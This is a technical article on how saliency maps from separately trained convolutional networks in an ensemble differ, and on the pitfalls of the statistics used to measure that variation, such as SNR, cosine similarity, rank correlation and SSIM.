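# Explanation uncertainty in convolutional network ensembles: how saliency maps vary and how to measure it

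## What are saliency maps, ensembles and explanation uncertainty?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image contributes to a neural network's output. People use these maps to check why an image classifier chose a label, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "dog" relied on the dog or on the grass behind it. There are many procedures for computing saliency maps, and these are called saliency methods.

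A saliency map usually comes from a single trained network, but training is partly random. The software sets the initial weights at random, shuffles the training images and, in many designs, switches off random units during training. Two convolutional networks that differ only in these random choices can be equally accurate but give different maps for the same image. Explanation uncertainty is how much the maps vary across such networks.

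### The classifier and its scores

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At every position a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the layer passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For filter $o$ at position $(i,j)$ the result is

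$$c_{i,j,o} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\, f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big),$$

where $f$ is the layer's input, $u$ runs over its channels (red, green and blue in the first layer) and $\theta$ holds the weights. The results of one filter at all positions form a feature map, and the feature maps of one layer are the input to the next.

The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A saliency method can explain either the logit or the probability, and the choice matters.

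### The input gradient

The oldest of the methods in common use starts from a linear model. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

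$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient as a saliency map, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. For colour images, they took absolute values and kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so two networks whose scores respond in opposite directions to the same pixel can have identical maps.

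Why differentiate the logit and not the probability, which is what users see? The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Big).$$

The result is close to zero when $p_c$ is close to zero, because of the factor in front. It is also close to zero when $p_c$ is close to one, because nearly all the weight in the sum then falls on class $c$ and the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. With two classes, the expression reduces to $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the difference between the two logit gradients. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999, so the map fades for the images that the network classifies most confidently. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, left out the softmax for this reason when they compared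 the gradients of separately trained networks. Simonyan and colleagues left it out when they generated images to typify a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes.

Logits also have a drawback as a target. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all the logit gradients but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have different logit gradient maps.

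### Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

A logit can also go flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input:

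$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is therefore one half and the distance is 2, so the input's score is 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero whatever its role in the prediction, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

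Integrated Gradients was appealing partly because it was claimed to be the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Later authors found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave other sets of axioms that, within a class of attribution methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Such axioms determine how to divide the credit for one function's output, so they don't address whether a second training run would have produced the same function.

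SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivative at a single pixel while they altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network's classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivative fluctuated sharply. They concluded that a local average would be more informative than the value at one point, and proposed to add random noise to the image many times and average the maps:

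$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Judged by eye, SmoothGrad's maps looked best at a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of pixel values, and changed little beyond about 50 samples. SmoothGrad averages the maps for noisy copies of the image while keeping the network the same, so it neither measures nor averages over the differences between networks.

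Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only where the unit was active in the forward pass. The variant that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced also requires the backward signal to be positive. If $f_i^l$ is the activation that enters the ReLU and $R_i^{l+1}$ the signal coming back, the rule is

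$$R_i^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f_i^l > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i^{l+1} > 0]\cdot R_i^{l+1}.$$

The maps are sharp and show mostly edges and textures. They are no longer the gradient of any class score, and they can look nearly the same for different classes. In the paper *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) obtained almost the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer" from an image with a cat and a dog.

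Their own method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last, where the feature maps $A^k$ stand for larger structures but still keep their positions. It first averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, then forms a weighted sum of the maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

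Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map. The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of class $c$, since negative regions probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image. Grad-CAM maps therefore cannot show where networks disagree about fine detail, which may make them look more stable than other maps.

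### Other methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the class score, dividing it at each layer among the units below so that the total stays the same. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but replaces derivatives with differences between a unit's activation on the image and its activation on a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues identified a defect in both methods, which can produce different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal steps.

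SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cost sharing. It switches features from a baseline to their actual values in every possible order and averages the change that each feature causes. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which is far too many to try every order, so programs approximate the average. LIME creates many altered versions of the image, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose coefficients serve as the scores. Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of the image and observed how the classifier's output changed.

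### Deep ensembles and MC dropout

Seeing how a saliency map varies with training requires more than one network. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained separately on the same data from its own random initial weights. At test time, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities into one prediction and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A typical task is separating real astronomical events from artefacts in telescope images. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses an ensemble of convolutional networks for this task, averaging their probabilities and taking the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

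The computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that five networks are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Their advice concerns predictions; for saliency maps, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks per architecture.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout approximates an ensemble with a single training run. Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on after training, each pass of the same image uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different output, so each pass acts as an approximate ensemble member. MC dropout samples a smaller range of possibilities than a real ensemble because its samples stay close to the one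 solution that training found, whereas separately trained networks reach distinct solutions with regions of poor performance between them. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that MC dropout tends to understate the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights.

### From one map to a distribution of maps

The step from ensembles to explanation uncertainty needs little new machinery. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $D$ the training data and $T$ the training procedure, including its random choices. The trained weights are $\theta = T(\theta_0, D)$, and the saliency map for image $x$ is

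$$R = S\big(f_{\theta}, x\big) = S\big(f_{T(\theta_0, D)}, x\big).$$

For fixed weights and a deterministic method, $R$ is a single array. If $\theta_0$ and the choices inside $T$ are random, $R$ is also random, so a single image has a distribution of maps. Each ensemble member provides one draw from this distribution. The mean map is the average of the draws at each pixel, and the deviation map is their standard deviation at each pixel.

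Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, reach the same idea from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights given the data, called the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$. Drawing weights from the posterior and computing a map for each draw gives a distribution of maps, from which one can compute percentiles of each pixel's relevance. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) explains for LRP that a pixel whose relevance is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in 95 per cent of the explanations.

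The two routes define different distributions, though papers often treat them alike. An ensemble shows how the map would change if someone trained the network again. A posterior gives every possible set of weights a probability, but nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so the draws come from an approximation. Pituk et al. (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, tested several common approximations and found that they violate the coherence expected of Bayesian methods. It is therefore safest to treat the 95 per cent in the percentile reading as a statement about the sampled networks, not as a degree of belief about the image.

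A map depends on the network $f_\theta$, the method $S$ and the input $x$, and a change in any of them can change the map. Explanation uncertainty here covers only variation in the network, so the method and input must stay fixed. SmoothGrad varies the input. Comparing Grad-CAM with LIME varies the method, and maps from different methods can differ even without randomness. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

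LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP are random, so they give different maps for the same network on repeated runs. The spread of LIME maps across an ensemble therefore mixes sampling noise with real differences between members, and the only way to separate the two is to run LIME repeatedly on a single member. The choice of class also affects the spread. When members disagree about the label and each map explains its own network's prediction, one map may show evidence for "happy" and another evidence for "surprise", so the maps differ because they explain different classes. Fixing one class for all members avoids this problem. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, tried explaining both the predicted class and the correct class on a dataset of facial expressions.

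### Uncertainty attribution

Explanation uncertainty is different from uncertainty attribution, which identifies the pixels that make a network uncertain about its prediction. In a medical image, uncertainty attribution might mark a blurred patch that makes the diagnosis doubtful. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), a study of detectors for generated images, presents saliency maps from Bayesian versions of the detectors separately from uncertainty maps, which trace the detectors' uncertainty back to pixels. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro call explanation uncertainty "unrelated" to the explanation of a prediction's uncertainty.

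The same covariance matrix can be used to measure both predictive uncertainty and explanation uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley et al., 2024) measures predictive uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' outputs. It computes a saliency map for each member, then the covariance between the scores of every pair of pixels across the members. If each map's scores add up to that member's output, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of the outputs. The diagonal holds each pixel's own variance, which is the square of that pixel's value in the deviation map.

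A small case shows how far the two notions can still come apart. Suppose an image has two pixels and an ensemble has two members. Both members output 1, but the first gives the map $(1, 0)$ and the second $(0, 1)$. The outputs have no variance, so there is no predictive uncertainty to attribute. Yet the deviation map is $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the members credit different pixels. The covariance matrix is

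$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its entries add up to zero, as they should. The negative entries off the diagonal cancel the disagreement within the maps.

A common shortcut is to use the diagonal alone as the uncertainty attribution, as Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) do in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They state that this equates uncertainty attribution with uncertainty in the explanation only when the saliency method is linear in the prediction and conserves the total, which rules out LIME and sampled SHAP. But even under those conditions, the diagonal in the example assigns 0.25 to each pixel when there is no uncertainty to attribute. Bley and colleagues' second summary, which adds up each row of the matrix, correctly gives zero for both pixels.

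### Two aims of explanation

Variation between ensemble members means different things depending on why someone wanted the map. Woerl and colleagues distinguish two purposes. An auditor may want to know how one classifier reaches its decisions, for instance to check whether it is unfair or exploits leaked data. A scientist may care little about the classifier and want to learn which image features are related to the label. In their example, if a network can predict from an image of tumour tissue how a patient will respond to treatment, a map of what it used might help pathologists find a sign that nobody had noticed.

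An auditor examining one trained network knows its weights exactly. A deterministic method gives the same map every time it is applied to that network and the same input, so "uncertainty" is a misleading word here. A different map from another network is not evidence against this one. Variation between networks matters when a claim also covers other sets of weights, such as next year's retrained version or any network that the same training recipe might have produced. Whether the map is accurate for this network is a question of faithfulness, which has to be tested on the network itself.

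The initial weights have no connection with tumours, and Woerl and colleagues class them, together with the architecture, as extrinsic factors that should influence the map as little as possible. A structure that appears in one member's map but not in another's is a weak basis for a biological hypothesis, so averaging over members is a natural response. But not all the variation is error. If a slide contains two signs that each predict the outcome, some members may rely on one and some on the other. Each map could then be accurate for its own network but incomplete as an account of the disease.

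A deployed ensemble falls between these two cases. If a hospital uses the averaged prediction of five networks, an auditor has to explain that average, and the differences between the networks are part of the system being audited.

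## How is the variation between saliency maps measured?

Researchers measure the variation between saliency maps either by summarising all the ensemble members' maps together or by comparing the maps two at a time. The measures can give conflicting results, and some give fairly good scores to pure noise.

A small example shows how each one behaves. Suppose three members of an ensemble give these maps for an image with four pixels, all for the same class:

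$$A = (6,3,0,0), \qquad B = (3,6,0,0), \qquad C = (0,0,6,3).$$

Maps A and B credit the first two pixels but disagree about which matters more. Map C credits the other two.

### Mean and deviation maps

Let $R^{(m)}_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ in the map of member $m$, and let $n$ be the number of members. The mean map $\bar R$ and the deviation map $s$ have the entries

$$\bar R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} R^{(m)}_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(R^{(m)}_i - \bar R_i\big)^2}.$$

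In the example, the mean map is $(3,3,2,1)$ and the variances are $(6,6,8,2)$, so the deviation map is about $(2.4, 2.4, 2.8, 1.4)$. The mean map matches no member's map because it is nonzero at all four pixels, while each member's map is nonzero at only two.

Both summaries are computed separately for each pixel, so they don't show which pixels score high in the same map. Suppose A were $(6,6,0,0)$ and B were $(3,3,0,0)$. Every pixel would still have the same three scores, so the mean and deviation maps would not change, even though A and B would now have the same pattern at different strengths.

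Some authors divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to correct the variance for the small number of maps. The example's variances then become $(9,9,12,3)$. Dividing by $n-1$ raises the variance by half with three members but by only about 3 per cent with 30. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this divisor in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for networks that classify disturbances in electrical voltage.

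For a random method such as LIME, the variance at each pixel is the sum of a part from differences between networks and a part from the method's own sampling:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per sampled network, which measures only the sum.

### The coefficient of variation

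A deviation of 2 means little at a pixel with a mean score of 100 and a great deal at a pixel with a mean of 1. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro therefore divide the deviation by the mean, $\mathrm{CV}_i = s_i / \bar R_i$, to combine an explanation and its uncertainty in a single map. The example gives about $(0.82, 0.82, 1.41, 1.41)$. (The formula that they print for the deviation lacks the square root and so defines the variance. A ratio computed that way would double whenever all the scores doubled.)

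The division removes the information about whether a pixel matters. The third pixel, with scores of 0, 0 and 6, has the same coefficient (1.41) as a background pixel with scores of 0.001, 0 and 0. A map of the coefficient can therefore be brightest in regions where every member gives scores near zero.

Signed scores make this worse, because positive and negative values can cancel in the mean. A pixel with scores of 1, −1 and 0.03 has a mean of 0.01 and a coefficient of about 82. *Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021) criticizes the coefficient as a general statistic, and the faults it lists include mixed signs, the lack of an upper bound and a strong dependence on the mean.

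Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{CV}_i = \frac{s_i}{|\bar R_i| + \kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the third pixel's coefficient is 0.94 and the background pixel's coefficient falls to about 0.0005. But $\kappa$ has the same units as the saliency scores, so a value that works for Integrated Gradients may be far too large or too small for raw gradients.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

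The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) reduces the mean and deviation maps to one number. Woerl and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\bar R\|}{\|s\|},$$

where $\|v\| = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The example gives $\sqrt{23/22}$, or about 1.02. The two squared lengths always add up to the average squared length of the members' maps, here $23 + 22 = 45$. An SNR of 1 thus means that half of this total lies in the mean map and half in the variation around it.

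The SNR does not distinguish between forms of variation, so fine speckle that no viewer would notice can give the same value as maps that highlight different objects. Woerl and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of saliency methods with a second measure, structural similarity, and obtained a broadly similar ranking.

The SNR also has a bias in small ensembles. Suppose each map is a common signal $\mu$ plus independent noise, and let $V$ be the variance of the noise summed over all pixels. Averaging $n$ maps reduces the noise but does not remove it, so the expected squared length of the mean map is

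$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar R\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{V}{n}.$$

If there is no common signal, $\mu$ is zero but the second term remains. The SNR of pure noise is then near $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.45 for five members and 0.18 for 30. The formula also explains why Woerl and colleagues saw the length of their mean map fall as they added networks. They took this as a sign of uncorrelated noise.

The correction is to estimate $V$ with the $n-1$ variances and subtract the noise term:

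$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{corrected}}^2 = \frac{\|\bar R\|^2 - \hat V/n}{\hat V} = \frac{\|\bar R\|^2}{\hat V} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

In the example $\hat V = 33$, so the numerator is $23 - 11 = 12$ and the corrected SNR is $\sqrt{12/33}$, or about 0.60. If the numerator is negative, the maps give no evidence of a common signal. The correction gets smaller as the ensemble grows. If $\|\bar R\|/\sqrt{\hat V}$ is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.40 with five members and 0.57 with 30.

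The bias also affects estimates of how much averaging helps. The noise in a mean map shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Woerl and colleagues conclude that averaging 30 networks multiplies the SNR by about 5.5, raising it well above 1 for every method they tested. But the same multiplication raises the SNR measured for pure noise from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to 1. It is safer to correct the SNR for bias before multiplying.

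Even a mean map with a good SNR can be wrong at individual pixels. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the error at the worst pixel. For scores between 0 and 1 and an image of $d$ pixels, the error from having only $n$ maps is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a 224 by 224 image and 95 per cent confidence, 30 members give a bound of 0.49, which is half the scale. Five members give 1.2, which guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

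### Cosine similarity and its link to the SNR

Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two maps and ignores their overall strength:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for proportional maps, 0 for maps with nothing in common and −1 for exact opposites. If maps A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0 with map C, the average over the three pairs is 0.27, which is not close to the value for any pair. Readers need the individual values to see that A and B form one group and C another.

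Doubling every score in a map doesn't change its cosine with other maps. *XU-RS* (2026), which concerns explanations of language models, therefore uses the relative distance $\|A-B\|/\|B\|$ alongside the cosine. The relative distance between A and B is 0.63, and between A and C it is 1.41. The result depends on which map is in the denominator. For a map and its double, the relative distance is 0.5 with the double in the denominator and 1 with the original there.

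The cosine and the SNR are closely related. If two members' noise is independent, the expected value of $\sum_i R^{(1)}_i R^{(2)}_i$ is $\|\mu\|^2$, because the noise cancels on average. The expected squared length of each map is $\|\mu\|^2 + V$. For maps of similar length, the expected cosine between two members is therefore about

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + V} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}.$$

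SNRs of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to cosines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so readers can compare papers that report different measures.

In the example, the corrected SNR is $12/45 = 0.27$, which equals the average of the three cosines. The raw SNR is $23/45 = 0.51$, which equals the average when each map is also compared with itself. The small-sample bias is therefore the increase from including these self-comparisons, which always have a cosine of 1.

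Comparing each member's map with the mean map causes a similar problem. A, B and C have cosines of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.47 with $(3,3,2,1)$, for an average of 0.71. This is much higher than 0.27, partly because each map contributed a third of the mean and partly because averaging removes noise from the mean map.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank within the map and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. It suits cases where only the order of the pixels matters. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) used it to compare maps before and after small changes to an image. If no scores are tied, it reduces to

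$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \big(r_i - r'_i\big)^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps.

Saliency maps often contain many zeros, which tie in the ranking. Tied pixels should share their average rank, and the short formula no longer applies. For A and C, the short formula gives −0.70, while the correlation of the average ranks is −0.89. For A and B, the correlation of the average ranks is 0.78.

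The cosine of A and C is 0, but their rank correlation is strongly negative because correlation measures scores relative to each map's average. The pixels that score above average in A score below average in C.

Kendall's rank correlation instead compares how two maps order each pair of pixels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, defines it as $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both maps and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. The correlation, leaving out tied pairs, is 0.6 for A and B and −1 for A and C.

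Both versions weight the order of unimportant pixels as heavily as the order of important ones. In a large photograph, most of the ranked pixels are background pixels with tiny scores. Two maps can match exactly on the object and still have a low rank correlation because the background is noisy.

### Structural similarity

None of the measures so far uses the positions of the pixels. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave every result unchanged. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares small windows at matching positions and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one window as

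$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{2\bar A\bar B + c_1}{\bar A^2 + \bar B^2 + c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}.$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances across its pixels, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the range of possible scores. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. If the four pixels of the example form one window and the constants are zero, the similarity is 0.64 between A and B and −0.82 between either of them and C.

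The constants prevent division by zero, but they also make both factors equal 1 in a window where both maps are blank, so the maps count as identical there. Two maps with small highlights on a large blank background can therefore have a high SSIM even if the highlights are in different places.

Noise, by contrast, can lower SSIM. Binder and colleagues proved that, for given average scores and non-negative covariance, maps with no covariance have the lowest expected absolute SSIM, and independent noise has no covariance. From a low SSIM alone, we therefore cannot tell whether two networks highlight different parts of the image or their maps are merely speckled.

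There is no agreed threshold for similarity. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) requires an SSIM of 0.99, based on earlier work on how people perceive similarity between images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) uses 0.5 as the low baseline for repeatability, so a pair of maps with an SSIM of 0.8 would exceed that baseline but fall short of the 0.99 threshold.

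### Top-k overlap and intersection over union

People usually look only at the brightest part of a map. Top-k overlap measures agreement there. If $I_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored pixels in map A, then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{|I_k(A)\cap I_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) instead divides the number of shared pixels by the number of pixels in at least one of the two sets. When the sets are the same size, an overlap of $o$ corresponds to an IoU of $o/(2-o)$, so each measure can be calculated from the other. An overlap of 0.5, for example, is an IoU of 0.33, so results can look further apart than they are when one paper reports overlap and another reports IoU.

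In the example with $k=2$, A and B have an overlap of 1 and the other pairs have 0. The measure does not capture that A and B rank different pixels first. It also depends on how the software treats ties. With $k=3$, the third pixel in each of A and B must come from pixels that all score zero. Software that breaks ties by position would choose the same pixel for both and count this as agreement.

The average top-2 overlap in the example is 1/3, less than the 1/2 expected by chance. Each of the $k$ top pixels in one map has probability $k/d$ of being in a random set of $k$ of the $d$ pixels, so the expected overlap is $k/d$. For random top-10% sets, this is 10%, whatever the size of the image.

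In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used top-k overlap to compare networks that predicted the same class for an input. If two sets each contain a random 10 per cent of the features, their expected overlap is about 10 per cent, whether the input is a small colour image or a row of a table. The overlap varies less around that average when there are more features. For random sets that contain a fraction $q$ of $d$ features, its standard deviation is about $(1-q)/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 11 percentage points for a row of 64 features and under 2 points for an image of 3,072 numbers. A given excess over 10 per cent is therefore less likely to be accidental in the image. Apicella and colleagues suggest instead that chance agreement is more likely for the images, because the top 10 per cent of an image contains about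 307 numbers and the top 10 per cent of a table row only a handful.

Other measures scale each non-negative map to add up to 1 and compare the maps as distributions. One of these measures, histogram intersection, adds up the smaller of the two maps' scores at each pixel. The total is 2/3 for A and B. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) points out that this total equals one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the scores. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes the use of histogram intersection in research on where people look, where the maps are also called saliency maps.

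The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two such distributions are from their average. It is 0 bits for identical maps and 1 bit for maps with no pixels in common. For A and B, it is 0.08 bits. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) used it to pick the images on which different models' maps diverged most. These images show how large the differences can be, so they are not typical.

The table gives the pairwise results. Its last column shows the expected value for two of these maps if the pixels of one were shuffled at random.

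| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C | Average | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.78 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.33 | 0 |
| SSIM (one window, no constants) | 0.64 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Histogram intersection | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 IoU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

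The average agreement is below the shuffled level on every measure. Without this comparison, a cosine of 0.27 or a corrected SNR of 0.60 might be mistaken for weak agreement.

### Signs, shared zeros and rescaling

Choices made before the comparison, such as taking absolute values, can matter more than the choice of measure. Two maps of independent Gaussian noise have an expected cosine of 0. After taking absolute values, the expected cosine is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, because all the scores are now positive. The corresponding SNR is 1.32, so an SNR above 1 is not evidence of a common signal in maps of absolute values.

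Grad-CAM's final ReLU has a similar effect. Setting the negative values of Gaussian noise to zero gives an expected cosine of about 0.32 and an SNR of 0.68. Real Grad-CAM maps aren't Gaussian noise, but they still have an advantage when their scores are compared directly with those of signed gradients. Subtracting each map's average before computing the cosine removes this advantage and gives the Pearson correlation.

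The rank correlation between two saliency maps can depend heavily on whether the values keep their signs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a network's maps before and after replacing its trained weights with random ones. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

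Shared zeros are another source of artificial agreement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, examined this for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose black backgrounds score zero for every network. They generated random positive vectors and found a rank correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. The reason is that both rankings place all the zeros at the bottom. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the expected correlation for a large image is

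$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for $z = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $z = 0.8$, roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST image.

Leaving out the black pixels lowers the correlation but does not bring it to zero. The networks all still tend to give bright pixels large scores, because those pixels differ most from the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied random vectors by the same image, took absolute values and compared only the non-black pixels. The average rank correlation was still 0.424.

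Rescaling the maps can also change some measures of variation. Suppose all the scores in C were ten times as large. The cosines, rank correlations and top-2 overlaps would not change, but the mean map would become $(3,3,20,10)$ and mostly reproduce C. The corrected SNR would fall from 0.60 to 0.09, and the conversion to a cosine would fail because the maps would no longer have similar lengths. Scaling every map to the same length prevents one member from dominating, but it also magnifies the map of a network whose output barely depends on the image.

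Many programs rescale each map so that its scores run from 0 to 1. As Sundararajan and Taly note, this destroys information about magnitude. In the example, it turns the mean map into $(1,1,0.5,0)$ and the deviation map into about $(0.73,0.73,1,0)$. The fourth pixel would look unimportant and certain, although its deviation is larger than its mean. Chen and colleagues rescale maps this way only for display.

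The correlation between two saliency maps is undefined if either map is constant, because a constant map has no variance and calculating the correlation would require dividing by zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) assigns such pairs a similarity of 0. A different convention could change the average similarity if it includes many of these pairs.

### Smooth, centred and coarse maps

Random noise is a common baseline for similarity measures. Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps and obtained averages near zero for rank correlation and SSIM. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) repeated this with 100 pairs, and all its averages were below 0.04. These results confirm that unrelated noise maps score close to zero. But real saliency maps can easily score above this baseline, since they are smoother than noise and tend to highlight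 the middle of the image, where photographers usually place the subject.

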